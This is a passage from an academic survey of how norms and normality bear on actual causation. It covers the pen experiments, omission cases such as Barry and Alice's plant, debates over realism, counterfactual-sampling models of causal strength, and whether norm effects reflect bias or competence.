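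Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 using a scale from 1 to 7, on which 4 is neutral. They also tried a version in which the professor was allowed to take a pen.

| Who caused the problem? | Professor not allowed | Professor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| The assistant | 2.51 | 3.53 |

The assistant's score rose by about a point, although nothing about her in the story had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take such changes as evidence that people compare candidate causes. But the professor's average rating was only neutral even when he broke the rule, and when he didn't, participants tended to deny that either person caused the problem. The ordering predicts which person will score higher, but not whether people will agree that either was a cause.

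### Which state is the absence?

Anyone who treats absences as always typical has to say which of two states is the absence, and this isn't always clear. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. If breathing is the positive event, not breathing is a typical absence. The world in which she breathes and dies is then less normal than the actual one, so not breathing did not cause her survival. If holding her breath is the positive event, the world in which she breathes and dies is more normal than the actual one, so holding her breath did cause her survival. The verdict changes even though both models describe the same behaviour. Ranking worlds by how people normally function avoids this problem, because people normally breathe, whichever state we call the absence.

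## Whether defaults make causation depend on the observer

Whether the heat killed Alice's plant does not seem to depend on who is asking. The same heat would have killed the same plant in a world without people. Normality orderings make this harder to defend, because two people can agree about the weather, the soil and everything Barry and Carlos did, and still name different causes because they rank the possible worlds differently. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that building norms into causation means giving up realism about it, the view that what caused what does not depend on how people think or talk.

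Halpern and Hitchcock divide the objection into five parts:

- People disagree about norms, so causation would be subjective.
- Societies and institutions make norms, such as the rule about the receptionist's pens, so causation would be socially constructed.
- Moral norms carry values, so causation would carry them too.
- Norms conflict, so the context of a conversation would have to settle what caused what.
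- Normality comes in degrees, so causation would be vague.

Some of these problems are less serious than others. People made the rule about the pens, but whether the department has such a rule is still a matter of fact. Norms can be vague, but so can other things, such as whether a plant has died. Disagreement and conflict are more serious, because they seem to allow two careful people to reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

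Suppose Barry has promised nine neighbours that he would water their plants and has never done it. Alice, who doesn't know this, is the tenth neighbour to get this promise. Suppose also that most people who make such promises keep them.

| Standard | More normal | Was Barry's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| What Barry usually does | Not watering | No |
| What people who promise usually do | Watering | Yes |
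| What a promise requires | Watering | Yes |

The verdicts follow from the rule that a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. Judged by Barry's own record, the world in which he waters the plant is less normal than the actual world, so it can't be a witness. It can be one if the standard is keeping promises, because it is then more normal than the actual world.

Halpern and Hitchcock allow that statistical norms may be objective, unlike moral ones. But counting Barry's past behaviour gives the opposite answer to counting other people's, so someone has to choose whose behaviour to count. In discussing Livengood's unreliable neighbour, Halpern and Hitchcock also ask whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. If we count only Barry's own behaviour, he stops being a cause at some point between his first broken promise and his ninth,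 and nothing seems to determine when.

McDonald considers two ways out and thinks that neither restores realism. One is to find a rule for which norms count in each case, but such a rule would have to appeal to people's interests and purposes. The other is to say that causation always holds relative to a set of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* traces this type of view to work on causation in the law. Barry's omission would then be a cause relative to promising but not relative to his habits. This removes the contradiction, since everyone could accept both statements. But promising is a human practice, so what caused the plant's death would still depend partly on people's practices.

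### Objective equations, subjective verdicts

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that we should look for objectivity in causal structure, which the equations describe, rather than in actual causation. They say that once a modeller has chosen suitable variables, only one set of equations is correct, whatever anyone thinks about promises. Actual causation is a more specialised notion, which people use after the event to assign responsibility for an outcome. Philosophers tend to confuse it with causation in general, partly because we use the verb "cause" for both.

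If actual causation serves this purpose, it is less surprising that norms affect it. Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that when people name a cause, they usually identify something worth correcting. Someone who wants Alice's next plant to live would do better to make Barry more reliable than to change Carlos's travel plans. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested in 2010 that people pick out the dependence relations that will hold in other situations, which gives them a reason to focus on what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

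This reply concedes most of the objection, since Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is subjective, value-laden and the rest, and deny only that this is a fault. But the concession is limited, because their normality condition adds a requirement to the Halpern-Pearl definition, so a norm can remove causes from that definition's list but can't add any. If Barry had also promised to sing to the plant, and singing makes no difference to plants, no normality ordering could make his not singing a cause of its death. The two people in Beebee's drug company example could still disagree about whether the company's silence caused the injuries, but there would be one right answer to whether a warning would have prevented them.

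Moore can't accept the reply, because he needs to know what caused a harm before he can say who is responsible for it.

Hitchcock argued in 2017 that someone who already knows the causal structure of a situation gains nothing from a further notion of actual causation unless it helps them pursue goals, and that this is why norms are involved. McDonald answers that a concept need not exist because it is useful. People learn about causes partly from cues they can observe on a single occasion, such as one thing touching another or happening just before it, and the concept might derive from this way of learning. That is plausible for Suzy's rock and the bottle, but less so for Barry, who touched nothing and did nothing just before the plant died. A concept that people learned only from such cues might not cover omissions.

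The condition "once a modeller has chosen suitable variables" raises a different difficulty, because observers may choose different variables. In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) recalls R. G. Collingwood's example of a car accident that an engineer blames on the state of the road and a police officer blames on the speed of the cars. They may agree on every physical detail but emphasise different ones, which in this framework means using different variables. The same issue arises with Alice's plant, where one equation is correct for a model without Carlos and another for a model with him, so the observer has to choose a model before ranking any worlds.

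### What a system does when left alone

Causation would depend less on the observer if nature fixed the defaults. *Structural Equations and Causation* (Hall, 2007) distinguishes default from deviant states of an object or system. One natural way to draw the distinction is to define the default as what the system does when nothing acts on it. For example, an undisturbed body in space keeps moving whatever anyone expects.

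This works fairly well for moving bodies and dormant neurons, but it can't easily distinguish one silent or idle person from another. If nothing acts on Carlos, he stays in Australia and doesn't water the plant. If nothing acts on Barry, he doesn't water it either, so both omissions are defaults. A theory on which only deviant values can be causes counts neither omission as a cause, and a theory on which dependence is enough counts both.

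A defender might say that the promise changed Barry, because someone who has formed a plan will carry it out unless something interferes, much as a moving body keeps moving. If Barry meant to water the plant and a phone call distracted him, his omission departed from the course he was on, and Carlos's did not. But if Barry was lying and never meant to water it, his undisturbed course was to stay at home, so his omission was a default, just like Carlos's. The forgetful Barry would then be a better candidate for a cause than the dishonest one, which few people would accept. The obvious correction is to define Barry's default as what he had undertaken to do, but that makes the default depend on a norm again.

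Other work does not solve the problem. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) replies to Hall's theory with six counterexamples. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, still relies on a prior distinction between deviant events and states that are "regarded as the default", which leaves open who regards them that way.

### Leaving the stranger out of the model

In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) reject defaults entirely. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sorts their criticisms into three: defaults are unnecessary, because a better choice of variables gives the right answers without them; they are unclear, because they combine standards that can conflict; and they treat a bias in how people judge causation as part of causation itself. Blanchard and Schaffer complain that defaults "come close to a free parameter", a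 setting that theorists can adjust until they get the verdict they want.

Nappo supports this complaint with the example of a train that an automatic switch sends at random along a mountain line or a coastal line. The mountain line is blocked, but engineers can clear it by activating a security system. The switch sends the train along the mountain line, the engineers activate the system in time, and the train arrives. Their action was surely a cause of its arrival, but it is hard to say whether it was normal. Engineers may rarely clear a line, yet clearing it may be part of their job. Nappo thinks a modeller could only "reverse-engineer" the ordering from the verdict.

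He then changes the story so that the engineers activate the system every day as a precaution. Activating it is now typical, and a world in which they don't is less normal than the actual one, so the ordering implies that they did not cause the train to arrive. Nappo still judges that they prevented an accident on the day of the block. He offers no survey, but the case counts against the view that causal judgements always vary with what is normal.

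Blanchard and Schaffer's alternative works best for the needless antidote. They say that the usual model leaves out something essential, namely whether the antidote ever neutralised any poison. To the earlier variables (N = 1 for no poison, B = 1 for the antidote, V = 1 for survival) they add one more, here called T, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison:

T = (1 − N) × B

V = max(N, T)

The assassin added no poison, so T = 0. The antidote counted as a cause only if we supposed the assassin had. Under that supposition, the Halpern-Pearl definition now also requires the victim to survive when we reset T to its actual value. With N = 0 and T = 0, V = max(0, 0) = 0, and the victim dies. The antidote therefore fails the test even without an ordering. The match in the forest fire still passes a similar test, because the actual value of a variable for whether the match set the undergrowth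 alight would be 1.

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that Blanchard and Schaffer don't explain which structure is essential, and so leave open whether the requirement is objective. She replaces that requirement with a principle called Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include any partially mediating variable, roughly one that carries some but not all of one variable's influence on another. T seems to be one, because the poison affects the victim's survival directly and also by giving the antidote something to neutralise. Whether a variable partially mediates depends on the pattern of dependence, not on norms.

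However, adding structure doesn't distinguish Barry from Carlos. A variable for whether the plant gets any water would stand between each man and the plant in the same way. Blanchard and Schaffer instead remove a variable in such cases. Their rule is that a variable should only have values we are willing to take seriously. We can easily imagine a gardener watering the flowers, but not the Queen of England, so no suitable model includes her watering them. If Carlos's flying in from Australia is equally far-fetched, no suitable model includes that either.

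This seems to improve on Schaffer's earlier account, under which it was hard to explain how Alice could truly deny that Carlos's omission was a cause. If a cause must make a difference in some suitable model, and no suitable model includes Carlos, then the claim about him is false, so her denial is true.

### Whether the norms come back

Fischer asks what makes a possibility serious. He imagines someone who oddly believes that the Queen is in charge of the flowers and that the gardener is not supposed to water them. Following Blanchard and Schaffer's rule, this person would build a model that includes the Queen and omits the gardener, so the odd belief would distort the model as well as the verdict. Fischer concludes that considerations of normality probably guide the choice of variables as well as the defaults, and that it is better to keep those considerations in the defaults, where other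 people can see them.

Blanchard and Schaffer could answer that a serious possibility is one that could easily have happened, which need not depend on norms. But that is close to Bernstein's condition and has the same trouble separating Barry from the nosy neighbour. To leave the neighbour out of the model, they would have to say that we don't take her watering seriously because she hadn't promised anything. Nappo complains more generally that the proposal is hard to assess without a fuller account of suitable variables. Blanchard and Schaffer themselves present it as a heuristic for handling difficult cases, not as a complete theory.

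McDonald tries to keep both realism and the ordinary verdicts. On her view, which she calls causal relativism, one thing causes another relative to a background space of possibilities, a set of ways things could have gone differently. Relative to a space that includes Barry watering the plant but not Carlos flying in, Barry's omission was a cause and Carlos's was not. Relative to a space that includes Carlos flying in, his omission was a cause too. All these relations hold whatever anyone thinks, and none is more real than the others. Norms only affect which one people mean by "cause". *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* argues that even a model's accuracy is relative to a space of possibilities, so a theorist who uses models can't avoid the relativity by dropping defaults.

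McDonald's view is closer to Halpern and Hitchcock's than it first appears. Both sides can agree on what would have happened to the plant under any intervention, and that norms explain why Alice names Barry. Halpern and Hitchcock make actual causation itself depend on norms but call the structure beneath it objective, while McDonald holds that there are many objective relations and that norms influence which one people choose. She says the two views are compatible. The drawback of her version of realism is that "Did Carlos's omission cause the death?" has no answer until someone specifies the possibilities, and nothing in the world makes one specification the right one.

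### Deaths at sea

Halpern and Hitchcock describe people who disagree about causes but accept the same equations and differ only in their normality orderings. Fischer doubts that real disputes are usually like this. Moore, for example, denies that omissions are causes. His view would fit their description if he thought absences were generally normal, but he has no reason to think so, since living people breathe more often than not. Fischer thinks the idea works better as advice that people who disagree about a cause should put all the disputed variables into one shared model and use the defaults to record where their norms differ.

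He illustrates this with a dispute about rescue missions in the central Mediterranean, where more people died in 2016 than in 2015. Frontex, the European border agency, suggested in its risk analysis for 2017 that rescue ships near Libya were partly responsible. Fischer represents its argument with three variables:

- S stands for the presence of rescue missions.
- C stands for how dangerous the crossings are and how many people attempt them.
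- D stands for the number of deaths.

Rescue missions save people, so S lowers D directly. But Frontex claimed that the missions also encourage migrants to set out and let smugglers use worse boats, so S raises C, and C raises D. Frontex's conclusion requires this indirect effect to be larger than the direct one.

Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, rejected this argument in a 2017 report. It disputed the link from S to C and pointed to other influences on C, including a shortage of seaworthy boats and the actions of Libyan militias and the Libyan coast guard. It also described rescue as something that should normally be present. In its account, European states had pulled back from rescue at the end of 2014, and charities sent ships to fill the gap.

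This dispute mixes a disagreement about facts with one about norms. The factual question is whether fewer rescue ships would have meant fewer or safer crossings. Frontex inferred its answer by comparing 2015 with 2016, which works only if the other influences on C stayed the same. The normative question is whether withdrawing the ships is a real option, and people who think that law and morality require rescue don't regard it as one. If each side leaves out the possibilities it doesn't take seriously, readers can't tell whether a variable is missing because it would make no difference or because nobody should consider it. With Fischer's shared model, each side has to say which reason it has.

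The two reports didn't share a model, so this isn't a case of people agreeing on the equations and disagreeing only about the cause, but it does show why a shared model might help. Nor does it show that causation depends on the observer, since a realist could use defaults to record people's norms without treating them as part of causation. Still, sharing a model would help with the lapsed certificate. If one auditor says that the assistant's silence caused the user's mistake and another denies it, they can first ask whether she would have believed a correction. If they agree that she would have, the rest of the dispute is probably about whether the assistant ought to have spoken.

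### What would decide it

More evidence about the plant would not settle whether causation depends on the observer, because all sides accept the same equations. Evidence about people's judgements would help answer part of the question. An experiment about Nappo's engineers could vary only the routine, with everyone agreeing on what removing the block did. If the verdicts stayed the same, Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering would be wrong about an ordinary case. If they changed, researchers would still need to find out whether people were using the concept correctly or showing a bias.

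The nosy neighbour would be a sharper test. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people might count her omission as a cause if she saw the wilting plant, knew how much Alice loved it, and could have watered it with little trouble. Two people could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether her omission was a cause, because they disagree about what neighbours owe each other. Blanchard and Schaffer would then have to show that the two people take different possibilities seriously for some reason other than their views about duty, or say that at least one of the two people is mistaken. Unless someone can supply such a reason, a theory that counts Barry's omission as a cause but not hers has to use his promise, either in the ordering or in the choice of model.

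## Why abnormal events are called causes: the counterfactual-sampling explanation

Barry's promise makes it easy to imagine him watering the plant, though the promise itself had no effect on the plant. Some psychologists and philosophers think the ease of imagining this is why people call his failure to water it a cause, and they have turned the idea into formulas that predict how readily people will agree that one thing caused another. The formulas describe people's judgements, so they could be right even if norms have nothing to do with causation itself.

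The idea owes a lot to Knobe and Fraser's pen experiment, in which participants said that the professor who broke the rule caused the problem and the assistant didn't. Published figures for the professor's average rating disagree. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) gives 5.2 for him and 2.8 for the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7. His 5.2 is equivalent to 1.2 on a scale from −3 to 3, but the other published figure on that scale is 2.2. The two averages in *Cause and Norm* differ by 2.4 points, compared with about 1.5 in the 2010 replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose.

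In the original experiment, each participant rated either the professor or the assistant. Those who rated the assistant denied that she caused the problem, even though nobody had asked them to compare her with the professor.

### Imagining something more normal

Hitchcock and Knobe start from the fact that people consider very few of the ways things might have gone differently. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, but she is more likely to think about having drunk less the night before. The alternatives people consider tend to change what was exceptional and keep what was routine, as Kahneman and Miller described.

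Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky found this tendency in a story about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home when a truck driver runs a red light. In one version Jones had left work early, and in another he had taken a scenic route instead of his usual one. Participants finished a sentence beginning "if only", and they mostly changed whichever was unusual for him, the time he left or the route he took.

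On this explanation, participants readily imagine the professor not taking a pen, and they see that the receptionist would then have had one. She would also have had one if the assistant had not taken a pen, but participants are less likely to imagine that. Hitchcock and Knobe assume that people combine what is usual and what is right into a single sense of what is normal.

### From imagining to a formula

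Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggest that people sample alternatives, which means that they imagine them at random but imagine normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, use this idea to measure how strong a cause seems. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Imagine the candidate cause as either present or absent. The more normal it is, the more often you imagine it as present.
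2. If you imagined it as absent, keep the other conditions as they actually were and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether the cause was necessary.
3. If you imagined it as present, let the other conditions vary, again according to how normal they are, and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether the cause was sufficient.
4. Repeat many times. The strength of the cause is the proportion of checks that succeed.

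With enough repetitions, the result approaches

strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S

Here p is the chance of imagining the cause as present, N is how necessary it was, and S is how sufficient it was. The necessity and sufficiency checks treat the other conditions differently because people seem to do so too. A cause still counts as necessary if it was necessary only because of a coincidence, but it seems weaker if a small change in circumstances would have made it insufficient.

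In the story of the pens, the problem arises only if both people take a pen, so N is 1 for each of them. S is the chance of imagining the other person taking a pen. If people imagine a permitted act with probability 0.9 and a forbidden one with probability 0.1, the professor scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the rules allow both to take pens, each scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

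The formula therefore explains why the assistant seems more of a cause when the professor has permission. It predicts the size of the changes less well. In the replication, the two ratings moved by about the same amount, but under the formula the assistant's changes nine times as much as the professor's. The formula also gives both of them a high score when neither breaks a rule, which the participants did not do. But Icard and colleagues claim only to predict which way ratings will move.

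One such prediction is that one person's violation should matter more when the other person also breaks a rule. With the same numbers, breaking the rule raises the professor's score from 0.91 to 0.99 if the assistant has permission, but from 0.19 to 0.91 if she doesn't. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found this pattern for moral norms (1,000 participants) and norms of proper functioning (3,000 participants). An earlier study of 1,008 people, *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, supported two other predictions of the sampling model.

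### The plant in numbers

Icard and colleagues apply the formula to pairs of conditions, but it extends to the three that killed Alice's plant. Barry promised to water the plant, so suppose people imagine him not watering it with probability 0.1. Suppose they imagine Carlos not watering it with probability 0.999, and hot weather with probability 0.8. The plant dies only if all three conditions hold, so N is 1 for each, and S is the chance of imagining the other two together.

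- Barry's omission: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.999) = 0.98
- The heat: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.999) = 0.28
- Carlos's omission: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08

This ranking looks right, although it makes Carlos's omission a very weak cause, and Alice would say it was not a cause at all. A more serious problem is that Carlos's low score depends on Barry. If Barry had promised nothing, people would imagine him, like Carlos, not watering the plant with probability 0.999, and each man's omission would score 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (0.8 × 0.999) = 0.80.

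Carlos's score is ten times as high, although he has done nothing different. Barry's broken promise had been lowering it, just as the professor's violation lowered the assistant's. So the problem of profligate causes returns whenever nobody has broken a norm, which is when people would seem to have the least reason to name a stranger as a cause. Adding more strangers lowers the score only slowly, and with a thousand people like Carlos and nobody like Barry, each omission still scores about 0.30.

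The experiments by Henne and colleagues don't test this case. In the broken-machine experiment, Janet was always supposed to oil the machine, so her omission could have made Kate's seem less important. A better test would use a plant that nobody had promised to water.

### Correlation instead of necessity and sufficiency

Tadeg Quillien proposed another formula in 2020 and developed it further with Christopher Lucas. Their model also assumes that people sample alternatives according to how normal they are. In its simplest form, it measures the strength of a cause by the correlation between the cause and the outcome across the imagined worlds. A condition present in nearly all of those worlds can't account for much of the difference between worlds with the outcome and worlds without it.

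For the plant, the correlation is

strength = √[ (1 − p)/p × q/(1 − q) ]

where p is again the chance of imagining the condition and q is the chance of imagining all three conditions together, and therefore the death. With the promise, q is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.08. Without it, q is about 0.80. The two formulas give these scores:

| | Necessity and sufficiency, Barry promised | Necessity and sufficiency, nobody promised | Correlation, Barry promised | Correlation, nobody promised |
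|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry's omission | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| The heat | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Carlos's omission | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Correlation works much better for omissions here. Carlos's omission scores close to zero whether or not Barry promised anything, and if nobody made a promise, the heat is the only strong cause. But correlation fits Gill and colleagues' result less well. With the numbers used for the pens, the professor's violation matters slightly less, not more, when the assistant also breaks a rule.

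Both calculations assume that any watering would have saved the plant. In real cases, it may be unclear what would have happened instead of the omission, or whether it would have helped. Gerstenberg and Simon Stephan addressed this in a 2021 model of causation by omission, which they tested on interactions between moving objects. In the model, people's expectations affect which alternatives they consider, and they then use their intuitive understanding of physics to simulate the result. The more certain they are that the outcome would have been different, the more they regard the omission as a cause. If Barry was known to water plants with a teaspoon, people should be less inclined to say that his absence killed this one.

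### When either cause would have been enough

In the examples so far, the outcome needed all of its causes. The sampling models make a more surprising prediction when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In an example from Icard and colleagues, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is supposed to be there. Billy is also supposed to be there in one version of the case, but not in the other.

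If the detector goes off only when two people are there, Billy should seem more of a cause when he isn't supposed to be there, like the professor with the pen. If one person is enough to set it off, Billy wasn't necessary, because Suzy was there too, but he was sufficient. With N = 0 and S = 1, the formula reduces to strength = p, so the less normal Billy's presence is, the weaker a cause it should seem.

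Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with four stories and 480 participants recruited online. The first concerned breaking rules and the second concerned unusual events. After excluding people who had misunderstood the story, they had 426 participants in the first and 370 in the second. Participants rated their agreement that one factor caused the outcome on a scale from 1 to 7:

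| | Abnormal factor | Normal factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unusual events, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unusual events, either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed in both experiments, as the formula predicts. This is hard to explain if people simply exaggerate the causal role of anyone they blame, since the same bad behaviour lowered the ratings when either person's action was enough. Icard and colleagues report that none of the older measures of causal strength they examined predicted both the reversal and the effect seen when both factors are needed.

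However, the sizes of the effects do not fit the formula well. When both factors are needed, the formula makes abnormality raise a score by (1 − S) times the change in p, where S is the chance of imagining the other factor. When either factor is enough, abnormality lowers the score by the whole change in p. The drop should therefore be at least as large as the rise, but it was smaller in both experiments (0.93 points against 2.24 for rules, and 0.78 against 1.00 for unusual events). Ratings may not be proportional to the formula's scores. Something else might also raise the ratings of rule-breakers in both kinds of case, which Icard and colleagues allow for.

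Correlation does better on this point. If normal acts have probability 0.9 and abnormal ones 0.1, making Billy's presence abnormal raises his score from 0.69 to 0.94 when the detector needs two people and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 when it needs only one. But correlation makes a doubtful prediction about Suzy. When one person is enough, her score should rise from 0.30 to 0.94 if Billy isn't supposed to be there. In experiments that Kominsky and colleagues published in 2015, her rating stayed about the same, as the formula of Icard and colleagues predicts.

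None of these results shows that people sample alternatives. Icard and colleagues didn't test that assumption directly, and their formula would make the same predictions if p measured how normal something seems, regardless of what people imagine.

### Habits

The sampling explanation also has difficulties with what is usual. If people combine what is usual with what is right, an unusual act should seem more of a cause than a usual one when the outcome requires both. Kominsky and colleagues found similar results with games of chance. In one game, Alex wins if a coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. Participants were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when the dice roll he needed was very unlikely.

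Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, got a different result with the pen case. They distinguish what most people in a group do from what one person usually does. In their first study, 151 people read versions in which taking pens was either common or rare among professors and assistants. How common it was made no significant difference to the ratings, either in this study or in a second one that left out the rule about who could take pens.

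A person's own habits did affect judgments, but in the opposite direction from what sampling predicts. Participants were more likely to say that someone caused the problem if he regularly took pens than if he rarely did. In one version, they rated an assistant who often took pens with permission as more of a cause than a professor who rarely took them and wasn't allowed to.

In the story, the problem arises hours after the two people take their pens, and Sytsma and colleagues noticed that participants might have assumed a habitual pen-taker went back for more. They removed the delay and found the same effect. Their last study, with 760 participants, varied both kinds of typicality for both people, and again only the person's own habits mattered.

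Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that an unreliable neighbour's omission would seem less of a cause. The results with the pens suggest that Barry's record of nine broken promises might instead make him seem more of a cause. But those studies were about actions, and nobody in them had promised anything.

A defender of sampling could say that the rule against taking pens mostly determines what people imagine, so habits have little influence. This might explain a finding of no effect, but not a finding of a reversed effect. Livengood and Rose (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, conclude that norms clearly affect causal judgements but that no good theory yet describes exactly how.

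### Preventing something that would normally have happened

The sampling models have had more success with double prevention. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a story set in a bar. Mike knocks over a bottle and Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter pushes Jack, so he misses and the bottle spills. The spill depends on both Mike and Peter, but people usually say that Mike is more of a cause, and production theories seem to explain why.

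The sampling models imply that this preference should depend on Jack. Peter's push makes a difference only in worlds where Jack would have caught the bottle, so Peter should seem more of a cause when people can easily imagine the catch. In one version Jack was a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, and in another he was slow and could hardly reach it. Another 626 people rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Peter scored 0.60 when Jack was skilled and 0.53 when Jack was slow, while Mike scored 0.69 and 0.80.

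A second experiment tested about 2,000 participants on five new stories. In one, James gets tired after a morning of paperwork because a barista has secretly given him decaffeinated coffee. Depending on the version, James drinks coffee every day after lunch or almost never drinks it. Averaged over the five stories, people in the barista's role scored 0.82 when what they prevented was routine, against 0.67 for factors like the paperwork. When it was unusual, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.73. The evidence for this difference between routine and unusual cases was only moderate, and results varied a great deal from story to story.

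The experiments help explain why people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing by shooting down the enemy fighter. People may hesitate partly because they don't easily imagine the fighter reaching Suzy. Hall took this hesitation to show that production is the more central kind of causation. But Jack's skill and James's habits affected the ratings without changing what the productive cause did, so production alone can't explain those effects.

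The experiments give weaker support to the particular formulas. O'Neill and colleagues fitted both formulas to data from the first experiment, and correlation did slightly better than necessity and sufficiency. But each formula had four adjustable numbers to match four averages, so it is not surprising that they fit. The fitted numbers for necessity and sufficiency also look wrong. They imply that people imagined Peter's deliberate push more often than Mike's accidental knock, although in the story such knocks happened all the time.

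If the general pattern is right, it also applies to the email about the lapsed certificate. People should be more willing to say that deleting the email caused the user's mistake if her colleague always reported lapses than if he had never reported one before. In both cases, she would have learned the truth if the email had reached her.

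## Whether the effect of norms shows competence or bias

People who say that Professor Smith caused the shortage of pens may be right, or they may be making a mistake. The sampling formulas don't tell us which, because a formula can predict a common mistake as well as a correct judgement. Researchers have offered four explanations of why people name the rule-breaker:

- On the bias view, people want to blame him, so they exaggerate how much he contributed.
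- On the accountability view, they take "Who caused the problem?" to mean "Who has to answer for it?" and reply to that question instead.
- On the responsibility view, the ordinary word "cause" partly means "is responsible for", so they are using it correctly.
- On the competence view, the ordinary concept of a cause picks out abnormal conditions, whether or not anyone is responsible for them, so again people are using it correctly.

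### The speeding driver

The classic evidence for bias comes from *Culpable Causation*, in which Alicke (1992) gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who is driving home at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone when he hits another car and injures its driver. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Another factor always contributes to the crash, such as oil on the road or a branch covering a stop sign.

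When Alicke asked for the primary cause of the accident, 69 of the 87 students who had read about the cocaine named John, compared with 43 of the 87 who had read about the present. The first group also rated him as more of a cause, at 6.50 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.70 in the second group. John drives at the same speed and breaks the same speed limit in both versions, so it is hard to see how his reason for hurrying could change what he contributed to the collision.

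The effect has limits. In another of Alicke's experiments, 382 students read about Jack Starn, who poisons his business partner either on purpose or by carelessly reaching for the wrong jar. Alicke measured how much more of a cause Starn seemed than the other factors in the story. The score was 2.75 if he meant to do it and 1.94 if he didn't, but 4.98 if the partner would have lived without the poison and −0.95 if he would have died anyway. People may have distorted the facts to blame Starn, but their ratings depended far more on whether he had made a difference.

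The result about John may also have other explanations. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) report that when Justin Sytsma repeated the study, people rated John's driving differently in the two versions. A worse driver may really contribute more to a collision. A defender of the sampling explanation could add that John would not have been speeding without cocaine to hide. Having cocaine is less normal than having a present, so people may find it easier to imagine him having none and driving home slowly.

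Livengood and Rose describe a later experiment in which a homeowner shoots a man who is either a physician looking after the house or an ex-convict who has broken in. The man's character affected how far participants thought the homeowner caused his death, but it no longer helped to predict their answers once the researchers took into account how much participants blamed the homeowner. The bias view predicts this result. However, shooting a house-sitter also violates a norm more seriously than shooting a burglar, so the competence view predicts a difference between the two versions as well.

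### What the question means

A manager who asks "Who caused this?" may already know what happened and want to know who is accountable for it. Samland and Waldmann think participants in these experiments often understand the question this way. They support this with a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni. Phillips and Kominsky (2017) reused the story in *Causation and norms of proper functioning* with 610 people, 439 of whom passed the comprehension checks.

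Tom, who owns the garden, reads that mixing fertilisers can damage plants, and decides that his gardeners, Alex and Benni, should both use only one brand. Alex uses it, Benni uses another, and the plants they both look after dry up. In one version, Benni decides to use the other brand. In the others, he picks up the wrong one by accident, Tom forgets to tell him about the rule, or Alex lies to him about the rule to get him into trouble.

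Two results favour the accountability view. People were more likely to name Benni as the cause when he broke the rule, but breaking it did not have the same effect when the question was about the chemicals. Samland and Waldmann found that people no longer singled him out if he did not know he was breaking the rule. Both results make sense if participants were deciding who should answer for the damage, because a chemical can't answer for anything and ignorance is often an excuse.

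If norms affect causal judgements because the test question is ambiguous, clarifying the question should remove the effect. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports that norms stopped influencing causal judgements when participants learned the causal facts trial by trial instead of reading a story. But replacing written stories does not always remove the effect. The four experiments in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2020) used videos and asked about the cause of an outcome that had not happened yet. Participants still chose the factor that broke a norm more often, even though there was not yet any harm for anyone to be held responsible for.

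Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, who defend the responsibility view, think that ordinary speakers use "cause" in a single, partly normative sense. This fits their finding that people rated someone who regularly took pens as more of a cause, since someone who keeps taking pens may well be more responsible for a shortage than someone who takes one for the first time. The view is also easier to test than it first appears. If people are applying a concept of responsibility correctly, their causal judgements should depend only on things that bear on responsibility, so an agent's gender, for example, should make no difference.

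### What is worth changing

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the effect of norms on causal judgments shows competence rather than bias. They think naming a cause is useful because it identifies the factor most worth changing, and *Cause and Norm* gives three reasons why that factor is usually abnormal.

One reason to correct what was abnormal is that the remedy is more likely to work again. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer objects to using the word "and" more than three times a page. Either a different reviewer or removing nearly every "and" would have saved the paper, but only changing the reviewer is likely to help with the next one. Another reason is moral. Stopping the professor from taking pens corrects a wrong, whereas stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong.

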